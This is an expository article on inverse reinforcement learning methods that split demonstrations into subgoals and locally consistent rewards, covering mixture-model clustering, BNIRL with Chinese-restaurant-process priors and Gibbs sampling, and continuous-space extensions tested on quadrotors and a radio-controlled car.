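# Segmenting demonstrations into subgoals and locally consistent reward functions

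## What it means to split a demonstration by reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent, such as a driver, a mouse, a surgeon or a robot, is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The record, called a demonstration or trajectory, lists the states the agent passed through and usually the actions it took. From this record, an IRL method produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each state (or to each action in a state). An agent that collected as much of this reward as possible would behave roughly as the recorded one did. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give two reasons for inferring the reward instead of just copying the behaviour. Good rewards are hard to write by hand, and a reward often remains usable after a change in the environment that would make the copied behaviour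 useless.

Most IRL methods fit one reward function to the whole demonstration, which is a strong assumption for anyone who does several things in a day. A smaller body of work instead divides the demonstration into parts and fits a simple reward function to each.

### One agent, one reward

IRL nearly always describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the present state. The action value Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards.

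In a three-by-three grid, for example, an agent can move north, south, east or west, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent in the corner can stay there forever by pushing against the wall, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Each step of distance from the corner multiplies this return by 0.9. In the centre cell, the action values are therefore 8.1 for north and east, and 6.56 for south and west, which lead away from the corner.

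A perfect agent in the centre would never go south. Real ones do, so most of the methods assume a Boltzmann policy, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(α Q(s,a))

The number α controls how reliably the agent takes the better action. At α = 0 it moves at random, 25% in each direction. At α = 0.1 it goes north 27% of the time and south 23%. At α = 1 it goes north 41% of the time and south 9%, and at α = 10 it goes south about once in ten million visits. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling α, so you can't tell from a demonstration whether an agent wants something badly or just makes few mistakes. Researchers often fix α in advance for that reason.

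### The ambiguity of a single reward

IRL runs this calculation backwards. It computes the action values for a candidate reward, then the Boltzmann policy, then the probability of the recorded actions under that policy, and searches for the reward that maximizes this probability. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, illustrate the search with a single path across a five-by-five grid that avoids the puddles in the middle. Their algorithm gives the goal the highest reward and puddles a lower reward than bare ground. They point out that the path was also one of many shortest paths, so the walker might have missed the puddles by luck. The algorithm prefers a lower reward for puddles because it makes the observed path more probable, but this doesn't prove that the walker wanted to avoid them.

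More data would resolve the question of the puddles, but some ambiguity would remain because infinitely many rewards fit any behaviour. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the extreme case, in which the reward is zero or any other constant and every policy is optimal. If every cell of the small grid gives a reward of 1, every action in every cell is worth 10, so all routes are equally good. Arora and Doshi credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with first noticing the problem.

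The Boltzmann model rules out the constant reward, which predicts aimless wandering and so gives a low probability to an agent that heads straight for the corner. It can't rule out every alternative. Adding 5 to the reward of every cell raises all action values by 50 and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Potential-based shaping, which the University of Edinburgh slides trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, also leaves them unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) can be any number chosen for each state. Along a path the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does next. If Φ is 1 in the centre cell and 0 elsewhere, the agent gains 0.9 for entering the centre and loses 1 for leaving it. It behaves exactly as before, although anyone who read that reward as a list of aims would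 conclude that the agent likes the centre.

For this reason, Arora and Doshi advise against comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number. They prefer to measure how much true reward an agent would lose by following the policy that the learned reward produces.

### A round trip

An agent lives at the south end of a crossroads, with a bakery at the west end, a school at the north end and a shop at the east end. It leaves home, visits the three places in that order and returns. No single reward based on location explains this ordinary trip.

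Suppose the agent can also wait where it is. If leaving home was the best choice in the morning, it is still the best choice on return, because home is the same state both times, so an agent with this reward would repeat the trip forever. Waiting at the location with the highest reward on the route collects that reward at every step, and walking on collects less unless every other location on the route has the same reward. The round trip can therefore be optimal only if the reward is the same along the whole route, in which case staying at home would be just as good. Allowing for noise does not help, because the agent crosses the junction four times and leaves it once in each direction, so a one-reward model fitted to those four choices can do no better than choosing a direction at random.

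The trouble is that a reward, by the usual convention, may depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on the history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) follows this convention. One solution is to add the history to the state, with a yes-or-no flag for whether each place has been visited. Three flags multiply the number of states by eight, and the analyst has to know beforehand which places matter, which is much of what IRL was supposed to reveal. The other solution is to leave the state alone and let the reward change. The reward is at the bakery until the agent gets there, then at the school, then at the shop, then at home. Each of these rewards is a subgoal, positive at one state and zero elsewhere, and each leg of the trip is a shortest path to that state. Michini and How ran a loop of this sort in a grid world in 2012.

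Ng and Russell end *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), one of the field's founding papers, by asking whether one can still find "locally consistent" reward functions "for specific regions in state space" when behaviour departs strongly from optimality. Each such reward would explain what the agent does in one part of its world, though none would explain all of its behaviour. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet took this question as their starting point in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015). Their example is a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. The driving looks erratic as a single trip, but each half makes sense under its own reward.

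### Regions, steps and windows

The original question is about assigning one reward to each region of the state space. This suits an agent that wants different things in different places, such as a driver who cares about speed on the motorway and about pedestrians in town. It fails at the crossroads because the agent needs four different rewards there during the morning, but the region containing the junction has only one.

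A finer division labels each recorded step with an intention, which identifies the reward active at that moment, so steps with the same label can be far apart in time. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) uses a learned function to assign probabilities to K intentions from a step's observed context, then adjusts them by how well each intention's reward explains the action taken. Given the model's parameters and the demonstration, the labels of different steps are independent, so a demonstration of n steps needs only about n × K evaluations. The four passes through the junction can now have four different labels. However, only the context links the labels of neighbouring steps, and if it contains no information about earlier steps, the labels may switch back and forth rapidly.

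Cutting the record into time windows prevents the flicker, because each segment is a run of consecutive steps under one local reward. The round trip splits into four segments, with cuts at the bakery, the school and the shop, and the result reads like a plan. Cutting also introduces another ambiguity, about how many segments to use, because an extra cut can always improve a poor fit.

### Sorting whole demonstrations

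An earlier approach by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues kept each demonstration whole. In their example, a driver tries to get to the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. Given a set of such trips without labels, they wanted to recover both the groups and each group's reward.

The statistical tool for this is a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several hidden sources, each with its own share of the total and its own distribution. Here each source is a reward function and each data point is a whole demonstration. The probability of a demonstration is the sum, over all the rewards, of the reward's share times the probability of the demonstration under that reward. The fraction of this sum that one reward contributes is the probability that the demonstration belongs to that reward's group. Long demonstrations are easier to assign to a group. If two rewards have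 equal shares and every action is 1.5 times as likely under one of them, the probability of that reward is 60% after one step and 98% after ten.

Fitting the model is circular because the groups and the rewards depend on each other. Expectation-maximization (EM) handles this by starting from a random guess and alternating between two steps. The E-step holds the rewards fixed and computes each demonstration's membership probabilities. The M-step holds those probabilities fixed and refits the rewards, here using ordinary IRL with each demonstration weighted by its membership probability. A round of EM never makes the data less probable under the model, but the process can settle on a local optimum, and a bad starting guess can ruin the result.

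Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on twelve paths through the puddle grid, five from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed five groups, but EM returned only two distinct policies and three copies. It assigned ambiguous paths partly to each expert. In a highway simulator, a person imitated four kinds of driver, from a safe one to one who hit every car and did not mind leaving the road. A learner that used the EM groups to interpret a new drive did better than one that ignored the old drives and one that treated them all as the work of a single expert.

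The number of groups was still a guess. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed the need to guess by letting a demonstration join an existing group with a prior weight equal to the group's size, or open a new group with a small fixed weight. They built this on Bayesian IRL (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which yields a probability distribution over rewards rather than one best answer. On a simulated highway with three driving styles, the method found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average and lost about 0.35 in value against the true reward. Treating every drive separately lost 0.52, and EM with room for six groups lost 0.89. EM with the correct number, three, lost 4.53 because it kept getting stuck in local optima. On twelve games of *Mario Bros* by four players, the method misplaced one game by the authors' count, though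 it also split one player's three games across two groups.

Choi and Kim say in their introduction that even a single agent's reward may change with the situation, but they assume in their model that it stays the same within a demonstration.

Problem size was another limit. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) observes that most methods for multiple intentions handle only discrete states, and cites an application of EM to students' behaviour that ran on 17 discrete features. Whole-demonstration clustering now avoids this limit by grouping demonstrations before learning any rewards. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) train a neural network to map each demonstration to a point, with similar behaviour close together, then group the points and learn one reward per group.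 They tested this on five simulated robots. Their groups matched the true ones perfectly on three and scored 0.84 and 0.78 out of 1 on the other two. On those two, a leading method that learns groups and rewards jointly scored 0.68 and 0.45, even with the right number of groups.

On one of those two, a robot arm reaching for six targets, the method found twelve groups because it separated elbow-up reaches from elbow-down reaches for each target. Mone and colleagues rightly count this as a discovery about the data. But the true reward depended only on the distance from fingertip to target, so the extra groups reflect how the arm reached, not different goals. Taken singly, the twelve rewards were further from the true reward (0.71, where 0 is perfect) than those of the joint method with six groups (0.62). They came closer, at 0.54, only after Mone and colleagues merged the paired rewards.

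### Labels that persist

None of these methods can handle the round trip, because they would put it in one group with one useless reward. Following a change of reward within a demonstration requires a hidden label that can change over time, as in a hidden Markov model. At each step, the hidden label generates what the observer sees (here the action), and the next label depends on the present one through a table of switching probabilities. If there are two labels and each persists from one step to the next with probability 0.95, segments last 20 steps on average. These probabilities group steps into segments, because relabelling a single odd step in the middle of a segment takes two switches, which are together 361 times less probable than keeping the same label. The model therefore relabels the step only if its action is more than 361 times as likely under the other reward.

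Two standard algorithms infer the labels. Baum-Welch, the EM algorithm for hidden Markov models, passes forwards and backwards through the record to find the probability of each label at each step, then refits the parameters. Viterbi finds the most probable sequence of labels, and the demonstration is cut wherever the label changes. Both compare every label with every possible successor, so the computation grows with the square of the number of labels. Nguyen and colleagues use both ideas, with a reward function as the hidden label. If the label can never switch, their model reduces to the EM clustering of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, with one reward function per demonstration.

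## 2012: Subgoals found without fixing their number

Nguyen and colleagues published that model in 2015. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (BNIRL, 2012) had already assigned a group label to each step of a demonstration. BNIRL infers the number of groups and the reward for each, but ignores the order of the steps.

Michini and How start from the difficulty of explaining a whole demonstration with one reward function. A complicated task needs a complicated reward function with many free parameters, so there is a large space to search. Each candidate also requires recomputing how much reward the agent could collect from each state. Dividing the demonstration into simple parts first would allow a very simple reward function for each, but nobody knows beforehand how many parts there are or which steps belong together.

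### The subgoal and the restaurant

The simple reward is a subgoal, which gives a positive constant c at one state g and zero elsewhere. In a grid of 400 cells, specifying a subgoal means choosing one cell, while specifying a general reward function takes 400 numbers. An agent with subgoal g follows the Boltzmann policy for that reward, taking action a in state s with probability π(a|s,g). The parameter α again controls how reliably it takes the better action.

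A subgoal can't express a wish to avoid something. If a walker goes round a puddle, BNIRL has to put a subgoal somewhere on the detour. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, point out that a combination of subgoals can reproduce behaviour as complex as a richer reward can. This is true of the walker's route, but anyone who read the subgoals as aims would conclude that the walker wanted to visit that spot on the detour.

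Michini and How let the number of subgoals vary by using the Chinese restaurant process (CRP), which gives a probability for every way of dividing the steps into groups. Customers arrive one at a time at a restaurant with unlimited tables. Customer i joins a table where n people already sit with probability n/(i − 1 + η), and starts a new table with probability η/(i − 1 + η). In BNIRL, the customers are steps, the tables are groups, and each table has a subgoal. The concentration η controls how readily new groups form.

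For three steps with η = 1, the probability that all three share a group is 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Each of the other four partitions has probability 1/6, so pairing steps 1 and 2 and leaving step 3 on its own is as likely as pairing steps 1 and 3 and leaving step 2 on its own. In longer records too, the probability of a partition depends only on the sizes of its groups, so shuffling the steps doesn't change it. This property, called exchangeability, makes the computation easy but is also the source of BNIRL's main weakness.

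The expected number of groups grows roughly as η times the logarithm of the number of steps. With η = 1, it is 2.9 for 10 steps, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. The prior favours a few large groups but sets no upper limit on the number of groups.

Choi and Kim used the same kind of prior in the same year, with whole demonstrations as the customers. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) also used it this way in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. They pooled demonstrations from experts with two different rewards in a ten-by-ten grid and recovered the two groups perfectly, scoring 1 on the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how well two groupings agree and is about 0 for agreement by chance. Their one-reward baseline scored 0, as would any method that puts all the demonstrations in one group.

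### The joint probability

Michini and How assume that the agent produces each step as follows. It finds itself in some state. It picks a group according to the CRP, and if the group is new, it draws a subgoal for it from a prior P(g). Then it picks an action from the Boltzmann policy for the group's subgoal. No real agent chooses its aims by how often it has had them before, of course. The story is there to give every possible explanation of the record a probability:

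P(O, z, g) = ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g_zᵢ) × P(z) × ∏ⱼ P(gⱼ)

O stands for the demonstration, zᵢ for the label of step i, and gⱼ for the subgoal of group j. The first factor, the likelihood, is higher when the division into groups makes the recorded actions more probable. Maximising it alone could add groups until every action fit. The other two factors, the CRP and the subgoal prior, discourage extra groups. If there are 75 equally likely places for a subgoal, the subgoal prior multiplies the product by 1/75 for each extra group, so adding a group raises the product only if it makes the recorded actions much more probable.

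As Šošić and colleagues note, the formula covers only the actions. It takes the states as given and does not model how the agent reached them. It therefore makes no distinction between an agent that walked from the bakery to the junction and one that someone placed there.

### Two sampling steps

The task is to find labels and subgoals that have a high probability given the demonstration. There are too many combinations to try them all, since even ten steps can be partitioned in 115,975 ways. Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, which updates one unknown at a time. It holds the others fixed, computes the probability of each option for that unknown, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. After enough rounds, it visits each combination of labels and subgoals roughly in proportion to its probability.

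BNIRL starts with all the steps in a single group and a random subgoal. Each round then redraws the subgoal of every group and the label of every step. For the label of step i, exchangeability allows the sampler to treat the step as the last customer to arrive, whenever it really happened. The probabilities are

P(zᵢ = j | everything else) ∝ nⱼ × π(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ) for an existing group, and

P(zᵢ = new | everything else) ∝ η × π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g_new) for a new one,

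where nⱼ counts the other steps in group j and the sampler draws g_new from the subgoal prior.

Suppose a demonstration has ten steps, and nine of them currently form groups of six and three. With η = 1, the tenth step has prior weights of 0.6 for the large group, 0.3 for the small one and 0.1 for a new group. Its action has probability 0.2 under the large group's subgoal, 0.9 under the small group's and 0.5 under a newly drawn subgoal. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.12, 0.27 and 0.05, and dividing by their total of 0.44 gives about 0.27, 0.61 and 0.11. The step will probably join the small group, because its action fits that subgoal much better, even though the large group has a higher prior weight. It still has about a 27% chance of joining the large group in this round, and this randomness helps the sampler leave a poor arrangement.

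With η = 10 and the same likelihoods, the new group would have a probability of 56%. The choice of η often has a smaller effect than it does here. In the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), Michini used the CRP to sort points on a plane that came from five clusters and got nearly the same groups for every η from 1 to 10,000. However, most of those points each clearly belonged to a single cluster. A move in a grid can suit several subgoals, so the prior may matter more for a demonstration.

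The confidence α also affects the number of groups. As Michini explains, when α is close to 0, any action can be explained as a random mistake, so a single group can account for the whole demonstration. When α is very large, the model treats each slip as deliberate and adds subgoals to account for it. Since a larger c has the same effect as a larger α, neither has a natural scale. The number of subgoals found in a demonstration therefore depends partly on how careful the demonstrator is assumed to be.

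The second sampling step redraws the subgoal of a group while its members stay fixed:

P(gⱼ = g | everything else) ∝ P(g) × ∏ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g), with the product over the steps i in group j.

Michini and How print a sum over the steps here, but it should be a product. Their model makes the actions independent once the subgoals and labels are known, so their probabilities multiply. Šošić and colleagues use a product at the corresponding point of their own model, but *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) repeats the sum.

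Anyone who programs the method from the printed formula, which adds the action probabilities instead of multiplying them, will get different answers. Suppose a group has two steps, whose actions have probabilities 0.9 and 0.01 under one subgoal and 0.4 each under another. The sums are 0.91 and 0.8, which favour the first subgoal even though it makes one of the actions very unlikely. The products are 0.009 and 0.16, which favour the second by about 18 to 1. Adding also fails to accumulate evidence across actions. If each of 20 actions is twice as likely under one subgoal as under another, the sums give odds of only 2 to 1, while the products give odds of about a million to one. Michini and How's sampler settled on the correct subgoals in their experiments, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

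### Only places the demonstrator has been

In principle, any state could be a subgoal, but Michini and How allow only states that occur in the demonstration. This assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal, though not necessarily by the best route.

Most of the computation in IRL goes into finding the action values for a candidate reward. A method that adjusts continuous reward parameters has to recompute them at every iteration, because each iteration produces a new candidate. The restriction gives BNIRL a finite list of candidates, one for each distinct state in the record, so it can compute the action values for all of them before sampling starts. Each sampling step then only looks up stored values. A demonstration that visits 75 of the 400 cells in a grid needs 75 such computations, however many rounds the sampler runs. These computations are independent, so they can run in parallel.

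The drawback is that BNIRL can't find a goal the agent never reached. If a recording of a driver heading to the airport stops on the motorway, the last subgoal has to be on the motorway or at some earlier point. Šošić and colleagues give the example of two paths that approach the same goal but stop before reaching it. The natural explanation is a single subgoal where the paths would have met, but BNIRL may need a separate subgoal for each path.

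Michini and How loosen the restriction a little with feature subgoals. A feature is a property of a state with a whole-number value, such as its distance from a landmark, and Φ(s) is the list of feature values at state s. The feature subgoal for a list f is the set of all states with Φ(s) = f, and the agent receives c in any of them. With a feature that marks petrol stations, one subgoal could cover every station on the map, including those the driver never used. The candidates are now the feature lists that occur in the demonstration, and the rest of the algorithm is the same. An ordinary subgoal is the special case in which every state has its own list.

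### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Michini and How prove that, if the demonstration came from the model described above, the most probable of BNIRL's sampled explanations minimizes the expected loss as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The loss is 0 if every label and every subgoal is exactly right, and 1 otherwise. (The 2012 paper swaps these two values, and Michini's thesis corrects the error.)

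The proof uses the fact that every option in both sampling steps has a probability above zero, so the sampler can get from any arrangement to any other. Its samples therefore converge to the true posterior distribution, and the best sample converges to the posterior's highest point, which is the best possible guess under an all-or-nothing loss.

The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and Michini writes that it has generally proved difficult to establish when a Gibbs sampler has converged. The guarantee also covers only the search, not whether the subgoals match anything the agent wanted. The most probable explanation may not be the true one, and if the demonstrations contain too little information to tell two subgoals apart, even infinitely many rounds of sampling will not separate them. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator worked through subgoals of this kind, that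 α and η are correct, and that all the subgoals are among the visited states.

### Three tests on a grid

Michini and How tested BNIRL on three problems in a 20 by 20 grid with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and a move went in the chosen direction 70% of the time. The discount factor was 0.99. A simulated demonstrator always chose the best action for its true reward. To score a method, they counted the recorded steps at which its learned policy disagreed with the demonstrator, and averaged the count over 25 runs.

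In the first test, the demonstrator went to three subgoals in turn, at (10, 12), (2, 17) and (2, 2). The number of disagreements reached its minimum after about 40 rounds, and after 100 rounds the most probable subgoals were the correct ones. The only labels still unsettled were for steps whose action suited more than one subgoal, as when two subgoals lie in the same direction. A demonstration can therefore reveal an agent's subgoals without revealing exactly when it switched between them. Under the theorem's all-or-nothing loss, this result is wrong even though the subgoals are correct, so that loss is a poor measure of usefulness.

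For the second test, Michini and How gave the demonstrator a single reward, a randomly weighted sum of the distances to six reference cells. Having a single reward violated BNIRL's assumptions and suited the three methods it was compared with: a method by Abbeel and Ng that matches the average features of the demonstrator's path, maximum margin planning by Ratliff and colleagues, and the Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir. The data were five demonstrations of 15 actions each, all starting in the same cell. BNIRL, Abbeel and Ng's method, and maximum margin planning reached the same minimum within 20 iterations, and Bayesian IRL reached it after about 100.

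This is reassuring, but the violation was mild, because an agent with such a reward will usually head for a good cell and stay there, much as it would with a subgoal. A reward that slightly penalized the agent for every step on rough ground, for example, would have been a harder test.

In the third test, the demonstrator went around the loop five times, each time starting at (10, 1), visiting (19, 9), (10, 17) and (2, 9), and returning to the start. None of the three other methods converged. BNIRL did almost as well as before, and its most probable subgoals were the four true ones. It can do this because it labels each step rather than each place, so it would also handle the crossroads trip.

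Michini and How acknowledge that the other methods could not succeed on this test, but could handle the loop if someone divided it by hand or added time to the reward. The test therefore shows that a single reward fails on cyclic tasks, but it does not compare BNIRL with other ways of using several rewards.

In the second and third tests, BNIRL did about as well with feature subgoals as with ordinary ones. However, the loop test provides little evidence about the value of features, because its features were the distances to the four subgoals, which together identify almost every cell in the grid. A feature subgoal was therefore nearly always a single cell.

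All three tests used clean, simulated behaviour, and Michini and How describe their results as simple and far from exhaustive. They also scored each method on the steps it had learned from, so the scores measure how well the subgoals explain a record, but not how well they predict what the agent will do somewhere new.

### When the start-up cost pays off

The run times below come from the second test and show the effect of computing all the action values in advance. Michini and How reported the first two columns, and Michini added the next two in the thesis. The last column, calculated from the first two, is the iteration at which BNIRL's total time drops below the other method's if both run for the same number of iterations.

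| Method | Start-up (s) | Per iteration (s) | Iterations to converge | Total (s) | BNIRL ahead from iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 | 10 | 17.4 | |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.42 | 1.65 | 10 | 16.9 | 11 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.41 | 1.16 | 20 | 23.6 | 16 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 | 3.27 | 105 | 344 | 5 |

Compared with maximum margin planning, for instance, BNIRL takes 14.89 seconds longer at the start but saves 0.95 seconds per iteration, so it catches up during the sixteenth iteration. Abbeel and Ng's method converged one iteration before BNIRL would have overtaken it. Michini deliberately chose an example in which the two methods would take about the same time. None of the programs was optimized, and the times are useful only for showing the trend.

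BNIRL works best when the demonstration is short and has many subgoals. It is generally slower than competing methods when the demonstration is long and has a single goal, because it computes action values for every state the agent visited, including those that were only on the way to the goal. Arora and Doshi also identify large state spaces and long trajectories as its main computational burden.

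Michini's thesis describes a partial remedy for large grids. The method computes values only for the cells in the demonstration and their neighbours, simulates an agent that follows those values, adds the cells the agent passes through, and repeats until it finds no new cells. In grids of more than about 1,000 cells, this was roughly ten times faster than computing values everywhere, and the learned policy disagreed with the demonstrator only slightly more often. Michini ran the method on grids of up to a million cells, then extended it to robots that move in continuous space.

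### A bag of steps

Because BNIRL ignores time, it can use steps recorded at scattered moments, with no trajectory to connect them. It can also pool several demonstrations of the same task, so all five first legs of the loop support the same subgoal. It doesn't matter where each demonstration begins.

But the model only partitions the demonstration. The steps in a group don't have to be consecutive, so a group may not be a single segment, although Arora and Doshi describe the groups as subtrajectories. The legs of the loop came out in order because the demonstrator made no mistakes.

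When an agent takes one odd step on its way to the bakery, the hidden Markov model described earlier relabels that step only if its action is more than 361 times as likely under the other reward. In BNIRL, the two labels have equal prior probability if each is assigned to 20 other steps. The odd step will then more often than not receive the other label if its action is even slightly more likely under that subgoal. Šošić and colleagues compare this to bag-of-words models of text, and argue that it leaves BNIRL poorly equipped to tell a slip from a change of intention. For the same reason, BNIRL may assign two visits to the same state to different subgoals even when the agent's aims never change and the agent has no reason to act differently the second time.

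The positions of the subgoals can also be misleading, because the Boltzmann policy depends on the absolute differences between action values. In a large grid with the reward and discount of the earlier three-by-three example, and α = 1, an agent two steps from its subgoal is 4.7 times as likely to step towards it as away from it. At 20 steps the ratio is only 1.3. A step is therefore better evidence for a nearby subgoal than for a distant one in the same direction. Walls have a similar effect. An agent can stay in a corner more easily than in an open cell, so a subgoal in the corner yields more reward and makes the agent more likely to step towards it. When Šošić and colleagues applied this likelihood to a path that ran straight up a grid, it gave high probability to the top corners, although the path gave no particular reason to favour them. The visited-state restriction hides much of this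 effect by excluding corners the agent never entered.

The lack of context does most harm in prediction. Suppose BNIRL has found all the right subgoals and the agent reaches a state it has never visited. Predicting its action requires knowing which subgoal is active. Michini and How propose choosing the most probable group for the new state after summing over all the actions the agent might take there. But as Šošić and colleagues pointed out, the probabilities of all possible actions under any subgoal add up to 1, so the choice depends only on the sizes of the groups and not on the state. If the ten steps of the worked example end up in groups of six and four, the weights for a new step are 6/11, 4/11 and 1/11, wherever the agent is. The method will therefore always predict that the agent is heading for the first subgoal, even if it is next to the second and walking towards it.

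Michini and How also mention visiting the subgoals in the order the demonstrator reached them. This works for repeating a loop, and it restores the order of events that the model left out. Šošić and colleagues observe that it needs a measure of distance between states to decide when the agent has reached a subgoal, and that it fails when the demonstrations are not aligned or the steps have no timestamps. They instead replaced the CRP with a prior that favours giving the same label to steps close together in space or time.

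## 2013 to 2015: Continuous robots and rewards shared between demonstrations

BNIRL needs a finite list of states and a table of action values for every candidate subgoal, which is a problem for real vehicles. Michini gives the example of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, moving in a vertical plane. Its state consists of two positions, a tilt angle, and their rates of change. Even with modest intervals, such as one centimetre for position, a grid covering one square metre would have more than ten billion states.

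Real-time dynamic programming, the partial remedy for large grids described earlier, does not solve this problem because it still needs a grid. It saves time by computing values only near the demonstration, assuming that good routes to the subgoals stay close to it.

### Comparison with a controller

Michini, How and Cutler (2013), in *Scalable reward learning from demonstration*, removed both the grid and the action values. Many robots already have a controller, a program that steers them to a given target, and it can serve as a rough model of the demonstrator. To judge whether a recorded step was heading for subgoal g, the method computes the action a_c that the controller would take if sent from state s to g. It then compares a_c with the recorded action a:

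P(a|s,g) ∝ exp(−α‖a − a_c‖²)

The last factor is the squared distance between the two actions, and α is again the confidence in the demonstrator. The sampler for groups and subgoals stays the same.

In Michini's tests, the controller commanded a velocity pointing straight at the subgoal. Suppose it always commands one metre per second and a pedestrian walks north at that speed. With α = 10, a subgoal due north has weight 1, one 10 degrees off has weight 0.74, and one 45 degrees off has weight 0.003. At a constant speed, a subgoal's distance does not affect its weight, so the Boltzmann policy's bias towards nearby subgoals disappears.

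This replaces a planning problem over the whole space with one quick calculation, but it only works if the controller moves roughly as the demonstrator does. If the controller ignores obstacles, a demonstrator who walks around a pillar will appear to have a subgoal beside the pillar.

Michini first tried the method on recordings of people crossing the atrium of a university building in Edinburgh. The data were 1,000 steps from paths that started in one corner and mostly led to one of four places. After about 400 rounds of sampling, the method had found a subgoal at each of the four places, and a fifth subgoal that Michini attributes to noise in the velocities.

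For the quadrotor tests, a person moved a switched-off quadrotor by hand while a motion capture system recorded its positions and velocities 20 times a second. The first recording followed a path with four corners, and the method placed a subgoal at each. In the second, the person moved the quadrotor at random between the corners of a square, and the method again found the four corners among the many crossing paths. The third recorded a flip, and the method placed one subgoal at the bottom and one at the top, where the quadrotor was upside down. Sampling took about three seconds for each recording. Michini sent the subgoals from the first and third recordings as waypoints to a real quadrotor, which flew paths close to the demonstrated ones.

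Michini compared these flights only with the hand-held paths, not with another learning method. Two waypoints leave out most of a flip, so the flight controller must have determined much of the motion. The tests do show that subgoals learned from a demonstration no aircraft could follow exactly can be used to produce a path that an aircraft can fly.

### Gaussian-process rewards

For tasks with no ready-made controller, Michini's thesis introduces Gaussian process subgoal reward learning (GPSRL), which estimates action values in continuous space. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates a function from its values at a few points. Its kernel is a formula for how strongly the values at two points are related, and the relation is usually stronger when the points are closer together.

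GPSRL uses Gaussian processes for both the reward and the action values. A reward at a single point makes little sense in continuous space, where an agent will almost never hit that point exactly. GPSRL instead fits a Gaussian process to one data point, the reward r at the subgoal. With the kernel that Michini chose, this gives a smooth bump:

R(s) = r exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance from the subgoal and ℓ sets the width of the bump. The reward falls to 61% of its peak at distance ℓ and to 14% at 2ℓ. The candidate subgoals again come from the demonstration, but GPSRL skips any state within a chosen distance ε of one already on the list. Otherwise, a recording with 100 samples per second would supply thousands of almost identical candidates.

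The action values come from Gaussian process dynamic programming, which computes values at states from the demonstration and interpolates between them. This avoids dividing up the whole state space, but relies on those states covering the regions that matter. The method also requires a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. As in BNIRL, the calculation must run once for each candidate subgoal.

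GPSRL also changes the Boltzmann formula by dividing exp(αQ(s,a)) by the largest value that any action could give, rather than by the sum over all actions. It finds this largest value by testing a range of actions. The best action then scores 1 under every subgoal. If a subgoal is so far away that the choice of action hardly affects Q, every action scores close to 1. Such a subgoal can look like a good explanation even though it predicts nothing, whereas a proper probability would penalize it.

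### Six manoeuvres or one sloppy turn

Michini tested GPSRL on a radio-controlled car. The state was the car's forward and sideways velocities, rate of turning and wheel speed, and the actions were the steering angle and commanded wheel speed. The state did not include position, so a subgoal was a way of moving, not a place. The transition model was a basic model of a car with slipping wheels, fitted to test data.

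A person drove the car with a joystick for 30 seconds, including some turns in which it drifted sideways. Within about 200 rounds, GPSRL converged to six subgoals, which Michini labelled stopping, driving straight, turning left, turning right, drifting left and drifting right. The steps assigned to each subgoal formed continuous stretches of driving even though the model, like BNIRL, does not use the order of the steps. Michini then added ten more 30-second drives with the same kinds of manoeuvre. The average number of subgoals over 25 trials stayed within two standard deviations of six, so more data did not simply produce more subgoals.

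In a second experiment, the number of subgoals found depended on α. The driver made right turns with three different radii, and Michini ran GPSRL 50 times at each of several values of α. It found one subgoal below α = 10, about three between 10 and 60, and more above 60.

Michini points out that the same recording could have come from someone repeatedly trying to make one turn. The differences between the three radii would then be mistakes, and the value of α at which a second subgoal appears would measure the driver's skill. This is useful if you already know what the driver was trying to do. Otherwise, you can't tell from the recording whether the driver intended three different turns or intended one and made it badly.

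Michini also turned the subgoals into options, which are reusable skills. An option has an initiation set (the states where it can start), a policy, and a termination condition. The option for a GPSRL subgoal can start within ε of any demonstrated state in its group, follows the action values already computed, and stops within ε of the subgoal. Michini compared three of the car's six options with the original driving, and the autonomous manoeuvres matched it closely without further training. Michini again did not compare the approach with another method.

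### Switched decision processes

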